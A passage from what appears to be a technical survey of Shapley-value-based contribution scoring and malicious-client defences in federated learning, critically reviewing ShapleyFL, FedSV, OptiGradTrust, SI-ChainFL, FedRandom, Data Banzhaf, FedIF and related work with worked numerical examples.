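After estimating the Shapley values for a round, a server can give clients with low values less weight in the average, exclude them, or combine the values with other evidence. ShapleyFL (2023) adjusts weights, FedSV (2024) excludes clients, and several systems from 2025 and 2026 combine Shapley values with other signals.

### How ShapleyFL weights clients

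Sun and colleagues designed ShapleyFL for clients with unusual or wrongly labelled data as well as for attackers. It never declares a client malicious. Instead, it changes how much each update counts and, in one version, how often the server picks each client. A round proceeds as follows:

1. The server picks some of the clients, which train and send their updates.
2. It estimates their Shapley values for the round by testing subset models on the validation set.
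3. It rescales the round's Shapley values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, by subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range.
4. It updates the scores of the clients that took part. The new score is 0.3 × old score + 0.7 × rescaled value. All other clients keep their scores.
5. It calculates each client's weight, which is the client's share of the sum of all scores. It multiplies each update by the client's weight, divides it by the client's probability of selection, and adds the results to the current model.

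The division in step 5 ensures that each client's influence over many rounds matches its weight, however often the server picks it. The simpler version, AFedSV, gives all clients the same chance of selection, while AFedSV+ makes each client's chance proportional to its weight after the previous round, up to a maximum of 1. Sun and colleagues show that the AFedSV+ rule minimises the variance of the combined update if all updates are about the same size.

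AFedSV+ divides each client's weight by its probability of selection, which largely cancels out the weight. If the server picks ten of 100 clients on average, a client with a weight of 2% has a 20% chance of selection, and one with a weight of 0.2% has a 2% chance. Weight divided by probability is 0.1 for both, so their updates count equally once selected. Only a change in the current round affects how much an update counts, because the weight already reflects that change and the probability does not. A client that has just received the lowest value counts about 30% as much as it otherwise would, so the server reduces the harmful update's influence but does not remove it.

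The effect on later rounds is much stronger. If a client starts with a 10% chance of selection and has the lowest value in three rounds, its score falls to 0.3³, or 2.7%, of its original value. Its chance of selection falls to about 0.27% if the other scores stay the same. It would then take part about once in 370 rounds, and the experiments lasted at most 150. Since a client's score can recover only when it takes part, AFedSV+ nearly excludes such clients, although it never classifies them as malicious.

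### Somebody always comes last

Like the normalisation that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, the rescaling stops early rounds from dominating the scores. But their method divides by the norm, which preserves the sign of each value, whereas rescaling from 0 to 1 discards it. In every round the client with the lowest value gets 0, even if all the clients are honest, and the client with the highest gets 1, even if all are malicious.

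The scores of honest clients also depend on whether an attacker is present. Four honest clients with values of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 receive 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The differences may be measurement error, but the server treats the first client as worthless for that round. If an attacker with a value of −0.200 joins them, the attacker gets 0 and the honest clients get between 0.986 and 1. Rescaling therefore works well when an attacker stands out but exaggerates small differences when no attacker is present. This does little damage if different honest clients score lowest in different rounds, but a client with a rare class may score lowest every time.

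### ShapleyFL's attacks and results

Most experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, each holding one or two classes, and ten clients per round. The server had 2,000 validation images. Two of the five settings had no attackers. In one, some classes were much rarer than others, and in the other, half of the training images showed classes outside the task but were labeled as classes within it. In the remaining three, malicious clients moved every label to the next class, added random noise to their images, or distorted their updates.

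The distorted updates were a mild attack. The malicious client multiplied every number in its update by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so no number changed sign and each stayed the same on average. Sun and colleagues prove that training makes progress, assuming only that each client's gradients are correct on average and that their scatter is limited. This attack fits those assumptions, but the proof doesn't cover an attacker who sends arbitrary updates.

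On CIFAR-10 with images from outside the task, AFedSV+ reached 58.22% accuracy. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 8.1% over plain averaging, 5.7% over S-FedAvg and 4.4% over a baseline they call FedSV. (This baseline uses the federated Shapley value of Wang and colleagues and is not the later detector of the same name.) It is unclear whether these improvements are relative or in percentage points. Sun and colleagues chose the weight of 0.3 for old scores by comparing test accuracy on this task. Accuracy ranged from 54.82% to 58.22% across the five weights they tried, so a poor choice could have removed most of the lead over the best baseline.

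On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply for every algorithm, including this one, when malicious clients shifted their labels. Sun and colleagues suspect that these clients' updates do great damage even at a low weight, which is an argument for removing the updates altogether.

They also tested AFedSV on Fed-ISIC2019, a collection of 23,247 skin images from several hospitals, which they divided among six clients. Two of the six sent distorted updates in each round. AFedSV's accuracy, with each class counting equally, averaged 64.24% over 25 rounds. In the introduction they claim an improvement of 13.8% over the best baseline, but in the results section the improvement is 13.4% over RFA, a robust method that replaces the average with the geometric median, and only 4.4% over the best baseline, which was again the one based on federated Shapley values. Wang and colleagues' scores therefore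 already provided most of the advantage over RFA.

The improvement over plain averaging was 25.1%, which is surprisingly large if the hospitals used the same mild distortion. Part of it may come from ShapleyFL ignoring data size rather than from resisting attackers. The largest client held 9,930 of the 18,597 training images and the smallest 351, so an average weighted by data size gives the largest client 53% of the influence. Results without an attack would show how much the new weights help when every client is honest, but Sun and colleagues do not report them for these hospitals.

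### How FedSV decides whom to exclude

In FedSV, Otmani and colleagues leave suspected clients out of the average altogether. All clients train and send updates in every round, and the server combines each client's previous score with its latest Shapley value:

new score = α × old score + 0.7 × Shapley value

Otmani and colleagues do not give the value of α. If it is 0.3, as in an ordinary running average, FedSV would react to a change in behaviour as quickly as ShapleyFL and much faster than S-FedAvg, which gives the latest value a weight of only 0.25.

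The server then looks for a gap between honest and malicious clients. It sorts the scores and considers every way of cutting the list into a lower and an upper group. For each cut, it adds up the squared distances of the scores from the mean of their own group, and it chooses the cut with the smallest sum. It compares the result with the sum for a single group:

- cost of one group = Σ (score − overall mean)²
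- cost of two groups = Σ (score − mean of own group)² + λ

If the objective value for two groups is no higher than for one, the server excludes the lower-scoring group for that round. Otherwise it keeps all clients. The penalty λ is meant to prevent a split when the scores are close together, and a higher λ makes exclusion less likely. The server does not need to know the number of attackers, which is an advantage over ranking clients and removing a fixed number. Excluded clients can return because the server continues to score their updates.

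### Why FedSV's rule excludes honest clients

Otmani and colleagues set λ to 0 in their experiments, which removes the protection. The sum is never larger when scores are measured from the means of two groups than when they are measured from one overall mean. Without a penalty, the server therefore always chooses two groups and excludes somebody in every round.

For example, the four honest clients with values of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013 have a sum of squares of 0.000005 as one group and 0.000001 as two groups of two, so the server excludes the first two clients. In a large group of honest clients whose scores follow a bell curve, the best cut is near the mean, so the server excludes about half of them. At the end of training, FedSV also returns a list of malicious clients, which are those it excluded in the last round. With λ = 0, this list always contains at least one client.

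A positive λ could prevent this, but Otmani and colleagues define λ in two incompatible ways. It is a fixed amount in one formula, as above, but a proportion in another, where the server splits the clients only if this reduces the sum of squares by at least the fraction λ. Suppose ten honest clients each have a score of 0.05 and ten malicious ones each have −0.05. The sum of squares is 0.05 if all the clients are in one group and 0 if they are split into two. If λ is a fixed amount, any value above 0.05 stops the server from excluding the attackers, even though the two groups are clearly separated. Otmani and colleagues allow values up to 1, which makes sense only if λ is a proportion.

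Even as a proportion, λ is hard to choose, because a value high enough to protect honest clients makes a lone attacker hard to catch. To spare the four honest clients, λ would have to exceed 0.8. At that level, with half of the clients malicious, the server would exclude them only if the gap between the two groups' means were more than four times the standard deviation within each group. With twenty clients, the gap would have to be five times the standard deviation to exclude four attackers, and about nine times to exclude one.

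The published algorithm also has the server mistakenly choose the cut with the largest sum of squares instead of the smallest. That cut puts every client in the lower group, so with λ = 0 the server would exclude everyone. This must be a misprint, because Otmani and colleagues correctly state the problem as a minimisation and could not have obtained their results with the printed version. Anyone who implements FedSV from the paper has to correct it.

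### FedSV against robust averaging

Otmani and colleagues tested FedSV on handwritten digits with twenty clients, each holding only three of the ten classes. Between four and ten clients were malicious. They ran each method 20 times, with 100 rounds per run, and compared FedSV with the median, the trimmed mean and two versions of Multi-Krum. They gave one version of Multi-Krum the actual number of malicious clients and set that number to half of all clients in the other.

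They report results only for sign-flipping, in which malicious clients reverse the sign of the weights. If the clients reverse the weights of the whole model, as the wording suggests, the attack is easy to detect by measuring accuracy, because a network with all its signs reversed recognises almost nothing.

With 40% malicious clients, the loss under FedSV was similar to that of plain averaging without attackers. Multi-Krum did equally well when given the number of attackers. Without that number, it still converged but had a notably higher loss. The median did not converge within 100 rounds. With 50% malicious clients, only FedSV worked. In every run, FedSV reached at least 80% of the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers, which is the threshold Otmani and colleagues use for a successful defence.

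Multi-Krum's results also show that excluding honest clients can reduce accuracy. The version that assumed 50% attackers was less accurate with 20% malicious clients than with 40%. According to Otmani and colleagues, malicious clients held half of the examples of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The updates of the honest clients with these digits were unlike the rest, so Multi-Krum never selected them. FedSV with λ = 0 could make a similar mistake, but the experiments were unlikely to reveal it because every FedSV run included at least four attackers, whose low scores would normally determine the cutoff. A run without attackers would have shown how many honest clients the server excludes.

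It is unclear whether FedSV can withstand a malicious majority. Otmani and colleagues claim that it can, but their stated maximum is ten attackers among twenty clients, which is exactly half. For one set of results, the proportion of attackers is 55% in the figure caption, which would be eleven clients, but 50% in the text.

They also tested backdoors and random noise and describe the results as qualitatively similar, but do not show them or their results on CIFAR-10. The missing backdoor results matter most, because backdoors are the attack that a score based on accuracy is most likely to miss.

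FedSV may also have had an advantage because the server scored clients on test data. Otmani and colleagues divide the digits into 50,000 training and 10,000 test images and don't mention a separate validation set. If the server used the same test images to choose clients and to measure final accuracy, the reported figure is probably somewhat too high.

### The same values under different rules

The decision rule can matter as much as the scores. The table applies four rules to the same invented values from a single round, with no earlier scores. The honest clients A, B, C and D have values of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013. In some rows, malicious clients M and N join them. For simplicity, the honest clients' values stay the same, although real attackers would change them.

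| Malicious clients | Exclude the lowest | Exclude negative values | ShapleyFL weights | FedSV with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Excludes A | Excludes nobody | A 0%, B 17%, C 33%, D 50% | Excludes A and B |
| M at −0.010 | Excludes M | Excludes M | M 0%, others 23% to 27% | Excludes M |
| M at 0.012 | Excludes A | Excludes nobody | A 0%, B 12.5%, C 25%, M 25%, D 37.5% | Excludes A and B |
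| M at −0.010, N at −0.200 | Excludes N | Excludes M and N | N 0%, M 18%, others 20% to 21% | Excludes N |

All four rules work when a single attacker's value is clearly lower than everyone else's. In the third row, M plants a backdoor and is as useful for ordinary images as C. None of the rules can distinguish M from C, but ShapleyFL and FedSV make matters worse by taking influence away from honest clients. M's weight rises from 20% in a plain average to 25% under ShapleyFL.

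The last row shows how two attackers can cooperate. N does so much damage that M looks almost honest by comparison. FedSV puts N alone in the lower group and keeps M, and under ShapleyFL M's weight rises from 0 to 18%. An attacker who controls several clients could therefore sacrifice one of them to protect the others. Repeating the calculation without N would expose M, but neither method does this within a round. FedSV still scores N's updates in later rounds, so N can keep protecting M.

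Excluding clients with negative values gives the best results in the table because the rule doesn't compare clients with each other. However, its results depend on the value of the empty coalition, and it can exclude an honest client like the one with pictures of deer.

### Shapley values as one of six features

Later systems rely less on a single score. In Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues (2025), in *OptiGradTrust*, the setting is a group of hospitals that train a model together, and the server calculates six features for each update:

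- how poorly an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce earlier honest updates, can reproduce this one
- how similar its direction is to that of an update the server computes from 1,000 trusted examples
- how similar it is on average to the other clients' updates
- its size
- the share of its numbers with the same sign as in the server's own update
- its Shapley value, measured by the loss on validation data

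A neural network combines the features, and a second component, trained by reinforcement learning, gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. An oversized update might therefore make a client stand out even if its Shapley value is normal.

The reward used to train the second component includes penalties for excluding honest clients and for trusting malicious ones. Calculating these penalties requires knowing which clients are malicious. A researcher who simulates attacks has this information, but a real server does not. The system would therefore have to learn from simulated attacks and might not recognise others. Karami and colleagues list its uncertain effectiveness against completely new attacks as a limitation.

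Karami and colleagues tested OptiGradTrust with ten clients, three of them malicious. The five attacks were enlarging the whole update, enlarging half of it, reversing its sign, adding noise, and using wrong labels; none was a backdoor. On non-IID data, OptiGradTrust's average accuracy was 1.59 to 1.74 percentage points higher than that of the best competing defence, FLGuard, which they had also developed. They also compared it with FLAME, which they describe as a system for users with several devices. A different system with the same name defends against backdoors, and it is unclear which one they tested. They did not compare OptiGradTrust with FedSV or any other detector based mainly on Shapley values.

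Karami and colleagues do not test the system without the Shapley value, so the results don't show whether it adds anything to the other five features. Leaving it out would save a lot of computation, because they use 100 random joining orders per round. With ten clients, that means about 1,000 tests, almost as many as exact values require.

Karami and colleagues provide evidence on whether a server should exclude clients at all. They report the precision of defences that make yes-or-no decisions with a threshold, meaning the share of flagged clients that are malicious. Depending on the attack, precision ranged from 27.59% to 69.23% on digits, from 36.5% to 100% on CIFAR-10, and from 42.86% to 75% on brain scans. Since 30% of the clients were malicious, flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 30%, so the threshold was no better than chance for wrong labels on digits. They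 conclude that continuous weights are preferable because they let doubtful clients contribute a little, but that conclusion depends on the attack. A small weight limits the damage from a slightly harmful update, but an attacker can offset the small weight by enlarging the update unless the server also limits the update's size.

### Testing the Shapley part separately

One of the combined systems, *SI-ChainFL* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), does include a test of its Shapley component. It is designed to predict surges in passenger numbers at Chinese high-speed railway stations. Instead of a central server, a committee of validators scores the clients, votes on which updates to accept, and records the result on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can alter unnoticed.

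Zhao and colleagues define a coalition's value as a weighted sum of three parts: how well its model predicts rare events, how diverse its clients' data are, and how good the data are. Data quality depends on figures that only the client can calculate, such as the proportion of missing records, so a malicious client can report perfect data. Suppose there are ten clients, the three parts have equal weight, and the nine honest clients each have a quality of 0.8. An attacker that claims a quality of 1 has a Shapley value of 0.125 for quality. If its value for predictions is −0.05, the false report raises its combined value from negative to (0.125 − 0.05)/3 = 0.025, leaving diversity aside.

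The experiments may not have used this value function, because the formulas for the faster calculation leave out diversity and quality. In those formulas, the validators estimate a coalition's predictions by adding up the changes that each client's update would cause on its own. This saves time but ignores most interactions between updates. Where the limits and thresholds in the formula have no effect, a client contributes the same amount to every coalition, and its Shapley value is the value of its update alone.

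The faster method also puts similar clients into groups, calculates one Shapley value per group, and divides it among the members in proportion to their positive effect on rare events. When the group's value is negative, this can rank the members in the wrong order. For example, if the value is −0.06 and the members' positive effects are 3, 1 and 0, their scores are −0.045, −0.015 and 0. The most useful client gets the lowest score, and a harmful client gets the highest because the method records its effect as 0.

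To find out what each component contributes, Zhao and colleagues tested the railway model with no defence, with the Shapley scores alone, and with the full system. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Free-riders resend old updates instead of training, and poisoners use wrong labels.

| Malicious clients | Attack | No defence | Shapley scores only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Free-riding | 65.83 | 84.49 | 93.33 |
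| 10% | Poisoning | 74.95 | 71.93 | 90.89 |
| 50% | Free-riding | 39.03 | 64.95 | 92.52 |
| 50% | Poisoning | 15.86 | 55.83 | 86.61 |
| 90% | Free-riding | 10.50 | 60.29 | 88.63 |
| 90% | Poisoning | 2.23 | 54.37 | 89.38 |

The Shapley scores helped a great deal when at least half of the clients were malicious. With 90% poisoners, they raised accuracy from 2.23% to 54.37%. With 10% poisoners, however, the model was 3 percentage points less accurate with the scores than without any defence. This could be due to chance, or to honest clients being excluded or underweighted.

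The validators' votes added another 9 to 35 points, so the scores account for only part of the full system's success. Zhao and colleagues do not say how a validator decides whether to accept an update. They also did not test the votes without the Shapley scores, so the votes might have been enough on their own. Oddly, the full system was more accurate with 90% poisoners than with 50%, which suggests that the results vary considerably between runs.

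The SI-ChainFL paper emphasises a 14.12-point advantage, with 90% poisoners, over RAGA, another defence based on the geometric median. In that test, its lead over FLTrust, which uses trusted data, was smaller, at 9.39 points. With only 10% poisoners, several competing methods, including FLTrust, were more accurate than SI-ChainFL on the railway data.

### Attackers who wait

Scores that build up over several rounds give attackers a reason to behave well at first. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who knows the defence, earns trust early in training and attacks when the model has almost converged. They argue that defences based on the size and direction of updates become weaker at this stage, because all updates shrink and honest and malicious ones become harder to tell apart. In their example, 20% of the clients labelled cats as dogs. Multi-Krum stopped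 the attack for about 20 rounds, but the attack's success rate averaged 41.97% over the next 30.

Che and colleagues take this figure to mean that nearly half of the malicious updates escaped detection. But an attack's success rate normally measures how often the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, not the share of malicious updates that escape detection. A few accepted malicious updates may be enough to produce many wrong answers.

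Secure-CHG, a system by Che and colleagues, filters updates by similarity early in training and switches to a form of Shapley value later. Its value function combines the clients' gradients with "hardness", the loss of the current model on a client's own data, instead of using accuracy on validation data. They expect malicious clients to have persistently high hardness, because the false labels conflict with what the model learns from the other clients. They derive a formula that gives the Shapley values for this function directly, so the server doesn't have to build and test subset models.

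Each client calculates its own hardness and reports it to the server. Che and colleagues assume that attackers control everything their clients upload, and an attacker who knows the method would have good reason to report a low figure. An honest client can also have high hardness. If its data include a class the model has not yet learned, its loss on its own data is high, just as it is for a client with false labels.

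Che and colleagues report that backdoors succeeded 2.3 times as often under Krum and twice as often under the trimmed mean as under Secure-CHG. Both rules use only the updates, so they have the late-stage weakness that Secure-CHG addresses. A comparison with a Shapley value based on validation accuracy would be a better test of the new value function.

### Defences that use SHAP

Some defences for federated learning use SHAP, a common method for explaining a model's predictions. SHAP also calculates Shapley values, but its players are input features, such as the pixels of an image, and its value function is the model's output when only some of the features are known. A high value for a pixel means that the pixel pushed the model towards its answer.

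A server can use SHAP to look for backdoors. If one client's model bases its answers on a few pixels in the corner of the image and the other models do not, those pixels may be a trigger. This can reveal a backdoor that does not affect ordinary accuracy, but only if the server examines an image that contains the trigger. SHAP values do not measure what a client adds to a group of other clients, so results for SHAP-based defences are not evidence for or against coalition games among clients.

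## 2023 to 2026: how stable the scores are

A server that excludes a client or reduces its weight usually acts on one set of scores from one training run. The same client might have received a different score if the server had combined the updates differently, if random steps in training had turned out differently, or if another participant had joined under two names. Several studies have measured these effects, and others propose scores that vary less.

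### Eight rules for combining updates

*On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) compares clients' scores when the same model is trained with eight different aggregation rules and no client is malicious. Five use averages: plain federated averaging, a version with momentum (which carries part of the earlier changes forward), and three rules that adapt the step size for each weight (FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi). The other three are the median, the trimmed mean and Krum.

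The experiments used three clients for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), and five for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The clients' data sets ranged from very uneven to almost equal in size, but had a similar mix of classes. With 70 repetitions and three lengths of local training, the experiments came to more than 20,000 training runs. In each run, Geimer and colleagues calculated Shapley values for every round, gave later rounds less weight, and converted the totals into percentages.

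With three clients, a client's share sometimes differed by 50 percentage points between two rules, and by up to 30 points between plain averaging and another rule. The differences were about as large with almost equal data sets as with uneven ones. Geimer and colleagues report shares, not rankings, so it is unclear how often the lowest-ranked client changed. A 50-point difference can move a client from last place to first, but a client that rises from 40% to 90% may have been first under both rules.

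They also compared the shares with the sizes of the clients' data sets, which they treated as the true contributions. With very uneven data sets, Shapley values were much closer to these than equal shares were. Even so, under plain averaging, the largest client error averaged 5 to 14 points. With almost equal data sets, equal shares were more accurate than Shapley values under any of the eight rules. The scores then differed mainly because of error, so a server looking for the lowest score would have flagged a client for no good reason.

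Krum produced the least accurate shares, probably because it keeps only one update. A client therefore adds nothing to a coalition if Krum picks another member's update.

The aggregation rule is arguably part of the game. If the server combines a coalition's updates differently, it gets a different model, and the clients' contributions may really change. Geimer and colleagues reply that clients are unlikely to agree on a rule that determines their pay but not the quality of the model. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The study does not report how much the shares change when the server repeats a run with the same rule.

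Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026), in *FedRandom*, try to make the scores more stable by averaging over many runs. In each round, the server picks one of the five averaging rules at random. It completes 30 training runs this way and averages each client's shares. For comparison, they averaged the shares from one run with each of the original eight rules. The shares varied less between FedRandom runs in 94% of 324 settings, and the standard deviation was at least four times smaller. Part of this improvement may come from leaving out Krum, which is among the eight rules but not the five.

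Greater stability did not make the shares much more accurate. The paper gives average distances from the true contributions for 36 combinations of data set, split and training length. FedRandom reduced these distances by a median of about 11%, and only three fell by more than a third, although the abstract reports reductions of that size in half of the settings. Thirty training runs may be acceptable for a few companies that want to agree on payments, but malicious clients have to be detected during the first run.

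### Scores with an attacker among the clients

In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025), Pejo, Biczok and colleagues also varied the aggregation rule, but included an attacker in some experiments. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with five clients and repeated each experiment ten times. Besides plain averaging, Krum and Zeno, they used FedProx, which keeps clients' models close to the shared model, and FedNova, which corrects for clients doing different amounts of local training.

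They calculated two scores for each client. One was GTG-Shapley, the approximation by Liu and colleagues, with loss as the value function. The other was based on the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the combined update, which measures how closely their directions match. They rescaled both scores to add up to 1 across clients, so the average is 0.2. The table gives the mean scores when one client trained on wrong labels.

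| Aggregation rule | GTG-Shapley, honest clients | GTG-Shapley, attacker | Cosine score, honest clients | Cosine score, attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.191 to 0.222 | 0.192 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Krum | 0.194 to 0.207 | 0.198 | 0.200 to 0.211 | 0.173 |
| Zeno | 0.186 to 0.209 | 0.210 | 0.206 to 0.208 | 0.172 |

The attacker never had the lowest GTG-Shapley score, and under Zeno it had the highest. Pejo and colleagues suggest that robust rules sometimes raise the attacker's score because they neutralise its update, so it no longer appears harmful. That is plausible, but the scores' standard deviations across runs were about 0.03 to 0.06, so these small differences may also be due to chance. The cosine score identified the attacker under all three rules.

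In another experiment, the share of random labels rose from 0% for the first client to 100% for the fifth. Under plain averaging, the client with 75% random labels received the highest GTG-Shapley score. The cosine score ranked the clients correctly under plain averaging, but under Krum it gave the two noisiest clients the highest scores. Krum adopts a single client's update, and if that client is noisy, the server compares every client's update with a noisy one.

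According to the abstract, the aggregation rule can substantially skew contribution scores, but the detailed results show smaller effects. Nearly all the statistically significant changes were in the cosine score, which varied so little between runs that tiny shifts were significant. With very uneven data, for example, the average cosine scores under FedProx and FedNova differed from those under plain averaging by at most 0.001. The GTG-Shapley scores were hard to tell apart under any rule. Pejo and colleagues interpret the evenness of these scores with uneven data as a sign that they measure data quality rather than quantity. However, the scores were just as even when the quality ranged from perfect to worthless, so they may have contained little information about the clients.

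Pejo and colleagues also show that dishonest clients can distort their own scores.

### One client with several identities

A participant can also change everyone's Shapley values by registering as several clients. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) gives an example with two sellers whose data are equally valuable, so each receives half of the proceeds. If one seller also offers a copy of its data under a second name, the proceeds are split equally among three names and that seller gets two thirds, although the copy is useless to the buyer.

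Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, show that this is a general problem. They study games with diminishing returns, where a player adds no more to a coalition than to any smaller coalition within it, and assume that a copy adds nothing once another copy is present. If a player in such a game copies itself once, the pair's total Shapley value is never lower than the player's original value and can be higher.

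In one example with three clients, a client adds 3 points when it joins first, 2 on average when it joins second, and 1 when it joins third. Its Shapley value is (3 + 2 + 1)/3 = 2. If it takes part under two names, only the name that joins first adds anything. That name joins before both other clients in half of the orders, after one of them in a third, and after both in a sixth, so the two names together get 3/2 + 2/3 + 1/6, or about 2.33. With three names the total would be 2.5. The coalition of all clients is worth no more than before, so the other clients lose what this client gains.

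*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same effect in an experiment with accuracy as the value function. One party held the digits 0 and 8, and the other held 2 and 8. As the second party created up to four copies of itself, its combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* that a participant can gain even without copying anything, by dividing its data among several names. They call this a shell company attack. The participant's total value across those names rises on average if the benefit of additional data shrinks quickly at first and then more slowly, as it often does in machine learning.

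Suppose one unit of data gives a model 60 points, two units give 80 and three give 86. Client A holds one unit and client B holds two. B adds 80 points if it joins first and 26 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 53, and A's is 33. If B registers each of its units as a separate client, the data stay the same, but there are now three equal clients with 28.7 points each. B's total rises to 57.3 and A's value falls to 28.7.

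The Shapley conditions do not prevent this because they apply to a game with a fixed set of players. Symmetry requires that equal players be treated equally, whether or not they belong to the same owner, and none of the conditions compares the game before a split with the game after it. The conditions therefore offer no protection when someone joins as multiple participants, although Geimer and colleagues call them particularly important in federated learning because this might happen.

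Lee and colleagues add a fifth condition, that a group's value must not depend on how the other data are grouped. They prove that the only method satisfying all five is to calculate a Shapley value for each data point and add up the values of each owner's points. In the example, B then gets 57.3 whether it registers once or twice. A server in federated learning cannot readily use this method, because each client sends one update for all its data and the server never sees the individual points.

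An attacker is also harder to detect when it splits into several clients. In the introduction's example with one honest client, a single attacker has a Shapley value of −20. If it takes part under two names, each has a value of only −6.7, which is easier to mistake for measurement error, although the total damage is the same.

### Giving every coalition the same weight

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, look for a score whose ranking changes as little as possible when measurements are noisy. They recommend the Banzhaf value, an older measure from cooperative game theory, which gives every coalition the same weight:

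β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size, so with ten clients, the single coalition of all nine others gets a tenth of the weight. The Banzhaf value gives that coalition a weight of 1/512 and puts most of the weight on medium-sized coalitions. In the three-client game from the introduction, the malicious client C has a Banzhaf value of −12.5 and the honest clients have 32.5 each. These add up to 52.5 instead of 60 because the Banzhaf value does not satisfy the efficiency condition, but ranking clients does not require that condition.

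Wang and Jia measure a score's robustness by its "safety margin", the smallest total change in the coalitions' values that can reverse the order of two players when one adds at least τ more than the other on average at every coalition size. They measure the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Leave-one-out has a margin of τ. With n players, the Banzhaf value has a margin of τ × 2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any score that satisfies the Shapley conditions other than efficiency. With ten players, this is 16τ, compared with 5.8τ for the Shapley value.

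This is a worst-case measure, but it also indicates how ordinary noise affects the scores. The next table gives the standard deviation, in points, of the difference between two clients' scores if the server's measurement of each coalition's accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Clients | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
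| 5 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.41 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

With three clients, the difference between two clients' Banzhaf values always equals the difference between their Shapley values, so both methods rank the clients identically. With five, the Banzhaf value is only slightly less noisy than the Shapley value. Using it would therefore have helped little in the experiments by Geimer, Pejo and their colleagues, which had three or five clients.

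Wang and Jia study individual training examples, which requires retraining a model on each coalition tested. Each retraining adds its own random error, and these errors largely cancel out when many coalitions count equally. In a federated round, the server builds all subset models from the same updates and tests them on the same validation images. An unlucky batch in one client's training or an unrepresentative set of validation images therefore affects many coalitions similarly. Equal weights don't remove these shared errors, so their advantage for detecting malicious clients is probably smaller than in the table.

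Wang and Jia repeated the valuation of individual CIFAR-10 images five times with different random seeds and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. In another experiment, Wang and Jia changed 10% of the labels in 13 data sets and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values. Random flagging would find about 10% of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value found 22% and the Shapley value 15%, so even with the Banzhaf value, the more stable score, nearly four out of five flagged images had correct labels. The Banzhaf value did better on eight of the data sets and the Shapley value on four, and they tied on one. On a fraud data set, the Shapley value found 65% of the wrong labels and the Banzhaf value 47%.

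Changing the server's measure of performance can reorder clients considerably, as Pejo found. The Banzhaf value also appears to be more stable under these changes. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) compares it with the Shapley value and a variant called Beta Shapley, and the Banzhaf rankings changed least on almost every data set. On passenger records from the Titanic, different measures agreed most about contributions to medium-sized coalitions, which carry most of the weight in the Banzhaf value.

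Splitting one client into several identities affects the Banzhaf and Shapley values differently. Han and colleagues prove that a player's total Banzhaf value stays the same if the player copies itself once and falls if it makes more copies, so copying earns no reward. But copying can still help an attacker avoid detection. If the attacker with a value of −20 splits into two names, each has a Banzhaf value of −10, which is easier to detect than the −6.7 under the Shapley value. With nine names, each has a Banzhaf value of only −0.08, compared with −0.44 under the Shapley value.

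### Scoring the direction of an update

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, avoid coalitions altogether. Their method, FedIF, calculates the gradient of the loss on the server's validation set once per round and compares it with each client's update:

influence of client i = (Δ_i / ‖Δ_i‖) · g

Here Δ_i is the old model minus the one client i returned, ‖Δ_i‖ is its length, g is the validation gradient, and the dot is the scalar product. The influence is high if the client moved the model in a direction that reduces the validation loss. For small steps, this is nearly the same test as in Bant, which measures how much each client's step reduces the server's loss. The difference is that FedIF first scales every update to length 1, so a client can't raise its score by enlarging its update. But the server still averages the models at their original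 size, so the scaling doesn't limit the damage an oversized update can do.

As in ShapleyFL, the server then rescales each round's influences from 0 to 1, keeps a running average for each client, and weights clients by their share of all scores. The running average gives the latest value a weight of γ, which Tang and colleagues set to 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for Fashion-MNIST. The published formula for the weights divides by the sum of all 100 clients' scores but adds up only the models of those that took part in the round. With ten participants, the weights would add up to about a tenth, so an implementation has to divide by the sum of the participants' scores instead. The weights also ignore data set size, so a participant that splits its data between two names could nearly double its total weight.

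The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, ten of which took part in each round. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In the second and fourth columns, 70% of the clients were bad, and 70% to 80% of their examples had wrong labels or small alterations designed to mislead the model. In the third column, 60% of the clients added strong random noise to their updates. AFedSV is the simpler version of ShapleyFL.

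| Method | No bad clients | Wrong labels | Noisy updates | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.52 | 44.30 | 36.65 | 55.98 |
| Krum | 47.35 | 26.28 | 46.69 | 38.61 |
| AFedSV | 63.06 | 49.07 | 50.12 | 57.02 |
| FedIF | 63.60 | 51.74 | 56.10 | 55.03 |

FedIF worked best against wrong labels and noisy updates, but it did slightly worse than plain averaging when clients trained on altered images. Tang and colleagues explain that training on such images produces updates that point in much the same direction as honest ones, and FedIF examines only the direction. On Fashion-MNIST, AFedSV was more accurate than FedIF in most settings.

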